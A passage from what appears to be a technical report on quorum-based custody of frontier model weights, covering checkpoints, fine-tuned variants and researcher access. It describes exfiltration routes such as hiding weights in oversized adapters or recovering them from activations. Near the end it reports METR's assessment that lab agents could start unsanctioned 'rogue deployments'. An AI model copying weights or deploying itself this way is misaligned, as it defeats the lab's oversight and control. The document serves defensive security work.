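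SIGMA looks far better in the table because its time excludes preparation. Das and colleagues count 255 to 419 GB of single-use key material per query for the models tested, and project 4.9 TB at 405 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the example lab's model.

Most of this research also has a different aim from threshold custody. It hides a customer's prompt from the company running the model, and the company's weights from the customer. In the two-party designs the company normally keeps its weights whole, which doesn't restrain its executives. PUMA is closer to custody because the weights reach the three computers already split. But the owner had the whole model before splitting it, and presumably trained it on machines that could read it.

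The security assumptions also fit insider threats poorly. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that every party follows the protocol and at worst tries to learn from what it sees. Only four defend against parties that cheat, which adds overhead. PUMA protects against one curious computer out of three, so two that pool their shares can read everything. If the same administrators run all three, they can collect the shares themselves.

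### Models that nobody holds in full

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep weights split with less overhead. It comes from Pluralis Research, a company that trains models across many participants' computers. Each participant holds one slice of the model, a run of consecutive layers, and passes its results to whoever holds the next slice. No participant has the full set of weights, but one could collect more slices by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names.

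To stop this, neighbouring participants keep changing their slices in ways that cancel out. For example, a model with two slices of one weight each, 6 and 4, multiplies its input by 24. If the participants double the first weight and halve the second, the slices become 12 and 2, and the model still multiplies by 24. A thief who kept the old 6 and later obtains the new 2 has a model that multiplies by 12. The real method uses large random matrices and their inverses, because a thief could easily guess a single number. The participants discard each matrix after use.

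Long and colleagues applied 10,000 of these changes to models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and found almost no effect on the output. Making one change every 30 seconds added 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to chip memory use. They also tried to repair a 1-billion-parameter model assembled from mismatched slices by training it further. This took at least 60% of the computing needed to train the model from scratch. If the ratio held for a model that cost $200 million to train, the thief would still save up to $80 million.

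These overheads are thousands of times lower than those of multi-party computation, but the protection is much weaker. Each participant can read its own slice, and participants who together hold all the slices at the same moment can reassemble the model. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that an attacker controls a small share of the machines, whereas a frontier lab's leadership controls all of them. They also ran their experiments as simulations on a single machine, which left out attacks that exploit timing or other side effects of real hardware.

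They also acknowledge the drawback that if nobody can assemble the weights, nobody can inspect or disable them. This would rule out some safety evaluations, and it would be strange for a lab to want this in its most dangerous model.

Slicing itself works over the internet at modest sizes. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists public training runs for models with 7.5 billion parameters in September 2025, 8 billion in May 2026 and 13 billion in September 2026. Pluralis ran the first on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards. The largest model is less than 1% of the size of the example lab's model.

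### The SL5 draft's rule on dual authorization

The most specific published requirement that touches on these designs is control AC-3(2) in the SL5 draft. The control comes from a US government catalogue of security measures and requires two people to approve any action on a list the organization chooses. Thiergart and colleagues add that the list should focus on operations involving the protected models or their keys. For weight operations, they require one approver to be a custodian, someone who has passed the highest of the draft's five levels of staff vetting. Their reason is that private companies cannot vet people thoroughly enough to rely on vetting alone.

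Threshold decryption and splitting the wrapping key would both satisfy the rule, which lists split-knowledge cryptography as one way to enforce it. But approval software also qualifies, so a lab could fully comply without splitting any key.

An ordinary threshold treats all keyholders alike, so three people who aren't custodians could open a 3-of-5 model. To require a custodian, the lab can split the wrapping key twice. It first divides the key into two random parts that are useless separately. It then gives each custodian a copy of one part and splits the other among the remaining keyholders so that any two of them can restore it. Every opening then takes three people, including a custodian.

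The underlying catalogue also suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. That is easy with 32-byte shares and impractical with 2 TB ones.

Thiergart and colleagues let each lab decide what counts as a weight operation, and the amount of work the rule creates depends on that choice. If loading a model onto a serving group counts, the example lab would need two people each time one of its 6,000 live copies restarts.

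### Which designs fit a frontier lab

Splitting the file, splitting the key and threshold decryption all end with readable weights in some machine. A chip runs a model by multiplying its weights by other numbers, and ordinary chips can't do that with encrypted weights, so software has to decrypt them first. The methods that keep weights hidden during the arithmetic take minutes or hours per token.

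A quorum therefore decides when and on which machine the weights become readable, but the lab needs another way to protect them after that. The main candidate is hardware that limits who can read a chip's memory. Gekker and colleagues rank using it to protect weights and other sensitive components as the fourth most important priority for AI security, so a lab can't assume the problem is solved.

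For stored copies, a lab chooses between splitting the key and threshold decryption. Splitting the key suits models that the lab opens a few times a year. The software is simple, and the keyholders need no servers and can bring their shares to a machine with no network connection. Threshold decryption is better for files that the lab opens every week or that share a wrapping key with many others, because each opening exposes only one file's key. It takes more engineering, and the keyholders' computers need to be online and run by separate administrators.

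With either design, the lab should assume after an opening that someone may have kept the data key. The key is only 32 bytes, so even a strict limit on outgoing data wouldn't stop someone from sending it out. To restore the protection, the lab has to encrypt the file again with a new data key and delete the old version and its backups. For the example lab, this means rewriting 2 TB after each opening, or 24 TB for a full training state.

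## Checkpoints during training

The example lab writes most of its stored copies during training, when waiting for people would be most disruptive. Its software saves a 24 TB training state every half hour for 90 days, including nights and weekends. When a machine breaks, the software has to load one of those states to continue. A quorum is easy to combine with saving these states, but not with loading them.

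### Saving without a quorum

With public-key encryption, the training cluster holds a public key that only encrypts, and the keyholders split the private key that decrypts. The example lab would use the pair like this:

1. Before the run, the five keyholders' computers create the key pair together. Each computes its own share of the private key, so the whole private key never exists in one place.
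2. Every half hour, the key service issues a new data key, and the training software encrypts the checkpoint with it.
3. The service encrypts the data key with the public key, stores the result beside the checkpoint, and has every machine erase the plain data key.

Nobody can open the encrypted checkpoint without three keyholders, but saving it requires no action from any of them. On a cluster of ten thousand chips, each process encrypts its own 2.4 GB piece of the checkpoint, which takes a modern processor only a few seconds.

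The public key isn't secret, and anyone who has it can make a file that looks like a genuine checkpoint. A saboteur could swap in a subtly altered model, and the software would load it at the next restart. The training software should sign each checkpoint with a key that stays inside the cluster, and the restart software should reject any file without a valid signature.

### Restarting is a read

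Large training runs break down several times a day. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, 419 of them unplanned. The run used 16,384 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

The unplanned interruptions alone come to 7.8 a day. If each restart had to wait 15 minutes for a quorum, the cluster would idle for 116 minutes a day, or 8% of the time, which is equivalent to switching off 1,300 of the chips for the whole run. Meta kept its effective training time above 90%, so the wait would have at least nearly doubled its lost training time. Reaching three people at 3 a.m. would probably take longer than 15 minutes. At Meta's rate, the example lab would need about 700 quorums in 90 days.

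Bigger clusters fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about 9 a day at eight chips per server. For 100,000 chips, it puts the gap between failures at 18 minutes. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a projection of about 14 minutes for 131,072 chips.

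| Cluster | Average time between failures | A 15-minute wait as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 chips | 3.1 hours | 8% |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 chips | 2.6 hours | 10% |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 chips | 18 minutes | 83% |
| Projection for 131,072 chips | 14 minutes | 109% |

Restarting a 100,000-chip job takes Meta up to 10 minutes. Adding the quorum's 15 minutes would bring that to as much as 25, longer than the average of 18 minutes between failures. That failure rate is nearly three times worse than simple scaling from the 32,000-chip job would suggest, so other clusters may fail less often. But even simple scaling gives a failure every 50 minutes, and the quorum would take up 30% of that time. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google reported several interruptions an hour from hardware failures.

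Newer training systems avoid many of these reads by recovering from the memory of machines that are still working. Salpekar and colleagues at Meta divide the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with a complete copy of the training state. When a chip fails, the other groups keep training, and the repaired group copies the current state from them. This cut the delay after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful training time from 44% to 80%. Software still writes a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, roughly every half hour, but Meta needs these checkpoints only when the whole system reboots.

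Kim and colleagues keep the state in memory that survives a crash of the training process, so a replacement process on the same machine can resume from it. They cite data from 19 large ByteDance jobs, where restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures.

These designs reduce how often anyone has to open a stored checkpoint, but they also move readable weights between machines without using the wrapping key. A replacement machine that joins a group receives its part of the model from its neighbours. The lab therefore has to use attestation to check that the machine is genuine and runs approved code before its neighbours send it anything.

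Even with memory recovery, training jobs need to read stored checkpoints quickly. Power cuts and software bugs can stop a whole cluster, and engineers also stop jobs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) counts 9,582 manual interruptions, mainly to change the code or test new settings.

### The working window

The practical remedy is a *working window*, a period during which only the training job that wrote a checkpoint can open it automatically. This requires a second wrapping key, the window key, which the key service holds whole.

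1. At the start of the run, a quorum approves the window. The approval names the cluster, the rules for approving code and an end date.
2. When the software saves a checkpoint, the key service wraps its data key with the window key.
3. After a crash, the restarting machines prove by attestation that they belong to the cluster and run approved code. The service then sends them the data key of the newest checkpoint, and no person takes part.
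4. When a day's checkpoints pass 24 hours old, the service picks one to keep. It re-wraps that checkpoint's data key with the quorum's public key and deletes the window version. For the other 47, it deletes the data keys altogether.
5. When the run ends, the service re-wraps the final checkpoint in the same way and erases the window key.

At the example lab, the keyholders would act once, at the start of the run. The window would hold 48 checkpoints at any moment, which fill 1.15 PB. By the end of the run, the lab would have about 90 checkpoints in the vault and would have destroyed the other 4,230.

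Re-wrapping does not change the 24 TB file, so anyone who kept its data key after a restart could still decrypt it. The service should therefore choose a checkpoint that no restart has loaded. With about eight restarts a day, at least 40 of the 48 checkpoints would qualify.

Once the service deletes every copy of a checkpoint's data key, the 24 TB file and all its backups immediately become unreadable, including backups that nobody listed. Staff can free the disk space later. The service's database contains the data keys, so the lab has to keep it out of routine backups or make those backups expire on the same schedule.

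The window protects against storage administrators, researchers who can reach the checkpoint folder, and an executive who asks for a copy of last month's model. It does not protect against someone who controls the training cluster, because the current weights are always in the cluster's memory and the newest checkpoint always opens automatically.

The weakest point is probably the approved code, because an engineer could add a line to the training software that writes decrypted weights somewhere else. ByteDance's manual restarts suggest that training code changes often, so requiring a quorum for every change would bring back the delays that the window removes. A second engineer can review ordinary changes, and a quorum can approve changes to the key service and the review rules. A reviewer may still miss a well-hidden line, which is one reason to also limit what can leave the cluster.

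### How long the window should last

Recovering from most crashes requires only the newest checkpoint, or the one before it if the crash damaged the newest. Two hours would be enough in those cases.

Silent corruption takes longer to trace because a faulty chip can produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, and training continues with a damaged model. In the 32,000-chip job, Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 interruptions (5.5% of the total) to this and other numerical problems. They traced these to seven servers, and finding each cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. ByteDance's engineers found that more than 10% of incidents were difficult to detect or trace.

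By the time anyone notices such a fault, every checkpoint from the last day may be bad. If 5.5% of the example lab's 700 restarts came from such faults, it would have 38 in the run, or three a week, and not all of them would need an old checkpoint. Engineers who have spent a day tracing a fault can wait an hour for a quorum, so the window doesn't have to cover these cases as long as the vault holds a good checkpoint to return to. With one checkpoint a day in the vault, a rollback repeats up to a day more training than it would if the lab kept every checkpoint.

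Lengthening the window from 24 to 72 hours weakens security only a little. It exposes more copies, but checkpoints from the same week are about equally capable. It also increases storage from 1.15 PB to 3.5 PB. A 24-hour window suits labs whose keyholders answer at weekends, and 72 hours suits the rest. Closing the window promptly when the run ends matters more than its length, because the last checkpoint is the finished model.

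### Reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, the example lab sends new weights to its rollout machines every 5 minutes, or 8,640 times in 30 days. Waiting 15 minutes for approval before each update would lengthen the cycle to 20 minutes and stretch the 30 days of training to 120. Even at 30 seconds per request, each of the three keyholders would spend 72 hours on approvals, at all hours for a month, and would probably stop reading the requests.

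The engineers who build these systems try to save seconds. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one production workload, chips sat idle waiting for new weights for up to 27% of the run time. Moonshot AI wrote *Checkpoint Engine* to update Kimi K2 across thousands of chips in about 20 seconds. The search company Perplexity built *fabric-lib* (2025), which sends weights directly from the training chips' memory to the rollout chips' memory. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ByteDance uses in production. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) compares several methods on Kimi K2, and *FlashNext-RL* (2026) gives timings for a smaller model.

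| System | What it sends | Receiving chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint Engine | Kimi K2, 1 trillion parameters | 256 | 16 seconds |
| LMSYS, older method | Kimi K2 | 256 | 53 seconds |
| LMSYS, newer method | Kimi K2 | 256 | 7.2 seconds |
| TensorHub | Mock model, 1 trillion parameters | 256 | 3.1 seconds on average |
| fabric-lib | Models of up to 1 trillion parameters | 128 | 1.3 seconds |
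| FlashNext-RL | 260 GB | 24 | 15 to 18 seconds |

The hardware and the start and stop points differ, so the table doesn't rank the systems. LMSYS also reports that the route through files on disk, which is the easiest to put under custody, takes several minutes. If a lab chose that route for security, copying would take up much of each 5-minute cycle.

The faster systems don't produce a file to encrypt. TensorHub's central server records which machines hold which version of the weights but doesn't store the weights themselves. A machine that needs a version copies it directly from another machine's memory. A custody register could use that record as a list of live copies, which most labs would otherwise have to build. But ByteDance also adds spare machines that other jobs can reclaim without warning, and each group that joins receives a full model, so any check on new machines has to run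 automatically within seconds.

When the job starts, the quorum therefore has to approve the starting checkpoint, the machines that may take part and an end date. The training and rollout machines then encrypt their traffic with temporary keys that only attested members of the job hold. The key service moves one snapshot a day into the vault and destroys the rest, as it does for ordinary training.

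Some labs send updates through storage. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trained a 1-trillion-parameter model this way and describes the method in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). After every training step, its software uploaded only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes, to a shared cloud folder. Fireworks AI, a separate company, ran the rollout clusters in the US and Europe that downloaded the changes and rebuilt the weights.

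Under threshold custody, a quorum would decrypt the starting model once at each cluster, and the small updates would be decrypted automatically. Anyone who holds a full snapshot and the updates that follow it can rebuild every later version. The lab has to treat a snapshot and its updates as one item, because a forgotten snapshot makes the whole series readable again.

### Training at several sites

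A training run spread over several sites needs a window at each site. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides a run among separate clusters, each with its own copy of the model. The clusters train independently and exchange pieces of their weights through a central synchronizer, so a failure in one doesn't stop the others. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year, 16 clusters did useful work 86% of the time, compared with 40% for one large cluster that could keep running on fewer chips after failures.

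Training on 16 clusters creates 16 complete live copies of the weights to protect, plus the synchronizer's. If all the sites shared one key service, a site that lost its connection couldn't open its checkpoints. Giving each site its own service avoids this, but a thief could then attack any of 16 services to get the same model. Separate services are probably still the better choice, because each site already has to defend a readable copy, and a site that loses its service can catch up from the other sites.

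Distance also slows the updates. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) cites a run in which sending a 62 GB model over ordinary connections to scattered rollout machines took 14 minutes per round. At that speed, sending the example lab's 2 TB would take seven and a half hours, so such systems send only the changes.

The SL5 draft bars large network transfers between weight enclaves, and Thiergart and colleagues say this kind of training may prove infeasible under that rule. They offer one speculative alternative, in which sites carry out reinforcement learning separately and synchronize once a day by shipping encrypted drives. That schedule would give a quorum time to approve each shipment. It would also cut the example lab's 288 daily updates to one, and the draft leaves open whether training would still work.

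### What goes wrong

Debugging is a common reason to copy weights out of the enclave. Salpekar and colleagues looked for faulty servers by repeating identical training on single machines and comparing the resulting checkpoints. An engineer might do this comparison on an ordinary workstation. If the engineer opened the checkpoint through the key service, the service's log will include an opening that matches no crash. There are only about eight crashes a day, so staff can check the log against the crash list every morning. If the training software wrote the copy unencrypted, the log has no record of it. A 2 TB copy is also less than 0.2% of the 1.15 PB that the cluster saves each day, so it wouldn't stand out in the total traffic. The lab therefore needs an alarm for any large write outside the checkpoint store.

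Failed deletions are easy to miss because training carries on normally. The service should hold about 48 data keys wrapped with the window key, one for each checkpoint in the window, and a rising count means that the deletion job has stopped. The count doesn't reveal keys that survive in a backup of the service. To find those, the lab can occasionally restore a backup on an isolated machine and check that an expired checkpoint won't open.

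Losing a key can destroy a run, and the loss goes unnoticed until someone needs the key. If the service loses the window key, training continues, but after the next crash the lab cannot open its recent checkpoints. It would have to restart from the newest vault copy, one to two days old. The lab can avoid most of that loss by also wrapping each data key with the quorum's public key when it saves a checkpoint, so that a quorum can open the latest one in an emergency.

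If engineers install the wrong public key at the start, every vault copy is useless. If the window key also fails on day 60 of a $200 million run, the lab loses about $130 million of training. Before the run and every month after that, a quorum should open a small test file wrapped with the installed key. Without such tests, worried engineers may keep a spare, unsplit copy of the private key, and anyone who finds it can open the whole vault.

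Evaluation jobs routinely read checkpoints. At Cursor, software picks up the checkpoint for each training step the company wants to test, assigns chips to the test and copies the weights to them across regions. The evaluation system therefore has standing permission to send any checkpoint to another region, in the compact form a thief would want. To detect misuse, staff should compare the key log with the test results and look for any time a checkpoint was opened without producing scores. It is safer to run the tests on machines inside the enclave, with their own short window, and let out only the scores and the model's answers.

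## Fine-tuned variants and researchers' access

After the example lab finishes training its one model, staff make 2,000 variants of it, and researchers ask to work on its weights directly. The keyholders acted once to start the training run, but they would have to act 2,000 times if each variant needed its own decision. A lab can spare them most of that work with a rule that bases a variant's custody on how it was made.

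### A rule for variants

| How staff made the variant | Custody it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | None of its own while its base is in custody | The file does nothing without the base |
| Merged model | Same as its parent | It contains the whole parent |
| Compressed version | Same as its parent | It has nearly the same ability in a smaller file |
| Distilled model | Depends on its measured capability | It contains none of the parent's weights but may have much of the parent's ability |
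| Version without safety training | Same as its parent in storage, stricter in use | It carries out requests that the released model refuses |

A variant with several parents gets the same custody as the parent with the strictest rules. If approved jobs can open the parent automatically for a limited period, as in the working window for training, they can open its merged variants the same way, without a quorum at each opening.

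The key service can apply most of this rule without anyone filling in a form:

1. A fine-tuning job asks the service to open the base model, and the service records that the job has read it.
2. When the job saves a file, the service issues a data key and wraps it under the strictest protection that applies to anything the job has read.
3. The service enters the new file in the register with the names of its parents.
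4. Anyone who wants weaker protection has to ask for it and attach test results.

With this default, an engineer who forgets about custody leaves a file overprotected, which is the safer mistake. But the default would put all 1,900 of the lab's adapters behind a quorum for little benefit, so adapters need an exemption.

### How adapters work

A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices, and most of its computation is multiplying a row of numbers x by a matrix W. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in W. Most adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product AB has the same shape as W. The output changes from xW to xW + xAB.

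Suppose W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million numbers. The engineer picks a *rank*, which is the width of the thin matrices A and B. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 to 128 as the typical range. At rank 64, A and B together hold 1.28 million numbers, or 1.3% as many as W.

The adapter contains only AB, the change to the base weights W, so nobody can work out W from it. Merging saves W + AB as a new model. Anyone who has both the merged model and the adapter can subtract AB and recover W, apart from small rounding errors.

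*LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, describes companies running thousands of adapters on a shared base model. In *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025) analysed a week of records from an unnamed company in October 2025 and found more than a thousand adapters in production, with hundreds on each of the popular bases. OpenAI reported in 2024 that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its service, but that total counts every model ever trained there, including any that nobody used again.

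Traffic is much more concentrated. On one base model in one region, Jaiswal and colleagues found that five adapters received more than 70% of requests, and they suggest merging popular adapters into the base and running them on dedicated servers. At the example lab, merging five adapters would replace 100 GB of files that are useless alone with five complete models totalling 10 TB. An engineer who merges them to get faster responses may not think of it as a security decision. The key service would still detect the merge, because the merging job has to read the base.

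Chen and colleagues avoid merging by keeping the adapters on a separate server, which computes xAB and returns it to the machines that hold the base model. Staff can then add or delete adapters without changing those machines. But the adapter server and the machines exchange data many times for each token, so the server has to be close to them, inside the same protected environment.

### When an adapter needs its own protection

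Adapters can be much larger than the usual 1% of the base. Chen and colleagues give these sizes at rank 64:

| Base model | Size of base | Size of one adapter | Adapter as a share of base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 140 GB | 1.05 GB | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 GB | 0.21 GB | 1.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 94 GB | 1.69 GB | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40 GB | 1.58 GB | 4.0% |
| Qwen3 30B A3B | 60 GB | 6.18 GB | 10.3% |

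The last three are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token. Their adapters store separate changes for each expert, and Qwen3 30B A3B has 128 experts. At that model's ratio of adapter size to model size, one adapter for the example lab's model would take 206 GB.

Large adapters give an insider somewhere to hide a stolen model. An adapter matrix A as large as the weight matrix W can be a copy of W. A size limit stops a single file from holding the whole model, but an insider could split the 2 TB model across ten fake adapters of 206 GB each, or 100 of 20 GB each. The 100 smaller files could go unnoticed among the 1,900 the lab already has.

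The exemption should therefore cover only adapters that an approved job wrote in a standard format with a limited rank, and the lab should track the total volume of adapters each person copies. The exemption should also end if the base model leaks, because anyone with the base model and an adapter has the complete variant. Some adapters need protection even if the base model stays secret, because of their training data. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* warns that a fine-tuned model can repeat some of its training data in its answers.

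An adapter can also change an approved live copy's behavior, including by undoing its refusals. The serving software should load only adapters with a valid signature, and the lab should sign an adapter only after testing how it changes the model's refusals.

### Customers' fine-tunes on cloud platforms

Customers of the large cloud platforms can fine-tune a closed model without receiving its weights. Microsoft tells customers of its pay-per-use serverless service that they cannot download a model they have fine-tuned, but that nobody else can use it and they can delete it at any time. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, AWS stores and manages the customer's model. These arrangements suit the lab because the base model stays on machines that already hold it.

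Both companies let customers encrypt their fine-tuned models with a key they control. On Bedrock, the customer gives the service a lasting permission to use the key, and Bedrock creates short-lived permissions for single operations such as copying the model. If the customer withdraws access, Bedrock can no longer decrypt the fine-tuned model. This gives the customer a veto, like that of one keyholder in a 2-of-2 scheme, but the veto depends on Amazon's own key service enforcing the customer's settings. It doesn't protect the base model, which the platform still has to decrypt for everyone else.

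Customers' fine-tuned variants can keep an old base model in service for years. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page says that existing customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, but that their finished models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. Microsoft extended fine-tuning of two 2024 OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, for customers who already used it, and reports that hundreds of customers run fine-tuned versions. A lab in this position can't move the base model into the vault until it is ready to switch off every customer's variant.

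Customer fine-tuning may become a smaller problem for the strongest closed models. Besides OpenAI's withdrawal, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced a newer kind of fine-tuning for two models with publicly downloadable weights, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. The lab doesn't need to guard a public base model, although the customer may still want to protect the adapter.

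### Distilled models

A lab has to test what a distilled model can do before deciding its custody. It can follow the draft SL5 standard, in which Thiergart and colleagues apply their strictest protections to "covered models", meaning models that exceed capability thresholds the lab chooses. The lab can run the distilled model through the same tests that put its parent in custody, and protect it in the same way if it exceeds any threshold. The testers should first give the model some extra training on the dangerous tasks, because a thief could do the same. Until the results arrive, the lab should keep the model in the same custody as its parent.

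The key service won't detect distillation on its own, because the training job may never open the parent model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect, partly because an adversary could use them for distillation. A lab can label large stored collections of a model's outputs with the model's name. When a training job reads a labelled collection, the service can record the named model as a parent and hold the newly trained model for testing.

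### Versions without safety training

Labs train the models they release to refuse harmful requests. Some also keep a version that doesn't refuse, often called *helpful-only*, which evaluators use to measure what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

The released and unrestricted versions are worth nearly the same to a thief. Gekker and colleagues point out that many safeguards are part of the weights, so someone who steals the released model could strip them out and distribute the result. An insider gains much more from the unrestricted version, because they can misuse it through an ordinary chat window without stealing anything. Forethought's imagined chief executive demands this version. Extra custody should therefore apply to running it, with a quorum approving each deployment, its users and its end date.

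A lab has model versions without safety training even if it never deliberately makes one. The 90 training checkpoints in the example lab's vault all date from before the phase that teaches refusals. They follow instructions poorly, but further training could fix that, so the lab should treat a request to open one as a request for an unrestricted model.

In online discussion of Forethought's paper, one participant questioned whether labs need helpful-only models at all, since a lab that relies on its model's values to stop someone from seizing power with it loses that protection in a version without those values. Someone replied that labs could do their internal work with models that keep some limits, make unrestricted versions case by case for evaluations, and delete those versions' weights afterwards.

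Threshold custody would make this proposal fairly easy to carry out. The lab can train the unrestricted version as a 20 GB adapter, encrypted under its own data key, with an approval that lasts, say, two weeks. When the evaluation ends, the service destroys the key, which makes the adapter and its backups unreadable. Merging the adapter into the base model would instead leave a 2 TB file on every machine that had loaded it.

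Deleting the adapter leaves its training data and settings, and anyone who can run fine-tuning jobs on the base model could use them to make the adapter again. The quorum therefore has to approve the job that removes the refusals as well as the deployment. Testing every new adapter for refusals would help catch people who skip the quorum's approval. The lab would also have to repeat the work for each release candidate, which gives evaluators a reason to ask for a permanent copy.

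### Who needs direct access

Most staff can work with a model by sending it prompts, but some research needs more access. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish argue that labs shouldn't respond to leaks by restricting outside auditors to prompts. They write that prompting alone is an unreliable way to find inputs that make a model misbehave, and that research into its internal workings is almost impossible without gradients (numbers that measure how small changes inside the model would affect its output).

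| Work | What it needs | What a lab could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings | Activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes) and gradients | An interface that returns selected results |
| Debugging | The exact numbers at the point of failure | Signed diagnostic tools, and a stand-in model to practise on |
| Evaluation | Mostly answers, and sometimes extra training to bring out hidden abilities | A prompt interface and an approved training job |
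| Post-training, including fine-tuning | Reading and changing all the weights | Approved jobs that accept the researcher's data and settings |

Volkov and colleagues also describe the January 2024 leak of a 70-billion-parameter model from Mistral. According to the reporting they cite, Mistral had shared the full model file with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them released it. Threshold custody at Mistral would not have prevented the leak, because the other companies already had their own readable copies.

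### The ban on interactive coding

Control CM-7(5) of the SL5 draft would allow only approved programs to run in weight enclaves, the isolated systems that read protected weights. This rule would apply to everyone who needs direct access. Code would have to pass testing and be cryptographically signed before entering an enclave. The control would also ban interactive coding.

In an interactive environment, such as a notebook, a researcher runs a line of code immediately and looks at the result before deciding what to type next. Much debugging and interpretability work is done this way, but these environments also make it easy to copy weights without review.

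Experiments would instead run on the lab's wider SL5 network, which has no connection to the outside world. Researchers there could run code that humans haven't fully reviewed. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write and run many of these experiments, and would confine them to machines with limited privileges. The experiments could send requests to a protected model through an interface but couldn't read its weights.

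Testing and signing each change would slow some researchers considerably. If it took 20 minutes per change, someone who could otherwise try 30 small changes in a four-hour notebook session would get through at most 12. There is little evidence on how large the slowdown would be in practice. Volkov and colleagues, writing about secure rooms for auditors, leave open whether productivity would fall by 20%, a factor of 2 or a factor of 10.

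### Making the ban easier to live with

A job template is a program that the lab has tested and signed once, with settings that researchers can change. A fine-tuning template might let them choose the training data, the rank of the adapter and the number of steps. Since the code stays the same, researchers could run it hundreds of times without another review. The settings need limits, because one that accepts a file path or code would let someone send the weights elsewhere.

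Thiergart and colleagues allow restricted query interfaces into an enclave, and suggest combining results inside it so that less data has to leave. This matters for interpretability research, which can produce a lot of data. If a model computes 10,000 activations per token at each layer and each takes 2 bytes to store, recording one layer for a million tokens produces 20 GB. Recording 60 layers produces 1.2 TB, more than half the size of the example lab's model.

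Raw activations can also reveal the weights. Suppose a tiny part of the model computes 6a + 4b. Entering a = 1 and b = 0 returns 6, and entering a = 0 and b = 1 returns 4, so two queries recover both weights. For a matrix with 10,000 rows, 10,000 suitable pairs of inputs and outputs are enough. The interface should therefore run the analysis inside the enclave, return only a chart, a score or a small sample, and cap each project's total output.

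Researchers can write and debug their code on a smaller stand-in model outside the enclave, then submit the working version for signing. Some faults appear only at full scale, but open models can help with those, since Kimi K3 is larger than the example lab's model. Stand-ins are less useful for interpretability, because findings about one model's internal workings may not hold for another.

**Secure rooms and locked-down laptops.** Volkov and colleagues propose letting auditors work freely inside a guarded room without phones or storage devices, or through a laptop that provides only a screen and keyboard. This would break the SL5 draft's ban on interactive coding, but it could suit a lab aiming for a lower security level. At 2 KB of text per screen, someone photographing one screen a second would need about 32 years to copy a 2 TB model. But a 32-byte data key fits on one line, so the system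 must never display one.

### AI agents as researchers

AI agents already do research work inside labs, and they raise the same access questions as human staff. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, assessed agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have made these hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months. The companies could withdraw silently or redact what they had shared, so the public account may be more favorable to them than a full one.

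An agent that can read weight files has one of the main things it needs to set up its own deployment. Labs should give agents the same templates and interfaces as people and no direct access to weights. Per-user limits that work for people can fail for agents, because a lab may run thousands of them. If each of 1,000 agents could take 2 GB out of the enclave per day, together they could take 2 TB, a complete copy of the example lab's model. The cap has to cover the whole group. Agents also write code quickly, and reviewers under pressure may hand the review to another copy of the same model, so a person should hold the signing key for code that touches weights.

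### Variants that lose their history

The custody rule depends on knowing a variant's parents, and routine copying and deletion can erase that information. Microsoft lets customers copy a fine-tuned model to another region or subscription, train the copy further, and delete the original without affecting the copy. A lab's internal tools may well work similarly.

Suppose an engineer at the example lab copies a merged model to another site, fine-tunes the copy and deletes the original. A clean-up script then removes the deleted model from the register. The new model is a complete 2 TB descendant of the lab's best work, but its register entry points to a parent that no longer exists. Someone reviewing the register months later might mistake it for a small independent project.

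To prevent this, the lab can keep register entries after it deletes the files, and store each model's ancestry in a signed label inside the encrypted file, so that every copy includes it. Software that converts or compresses a model has to copy the label to the new file. If a model turns up without a label, the lab should give it the strictest custody until staff have compared a sample of its weights with those of known models.

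### Calling a variant minor

A team with a deadline has an incentive to describe its variant as something that doesn't need custody. It might call a compressed model "distilled" or a merged model "experimental". The SL5 draft lets the lab decide which models are covered. The lab knows its models best, but it also bears the burden of protecting them.

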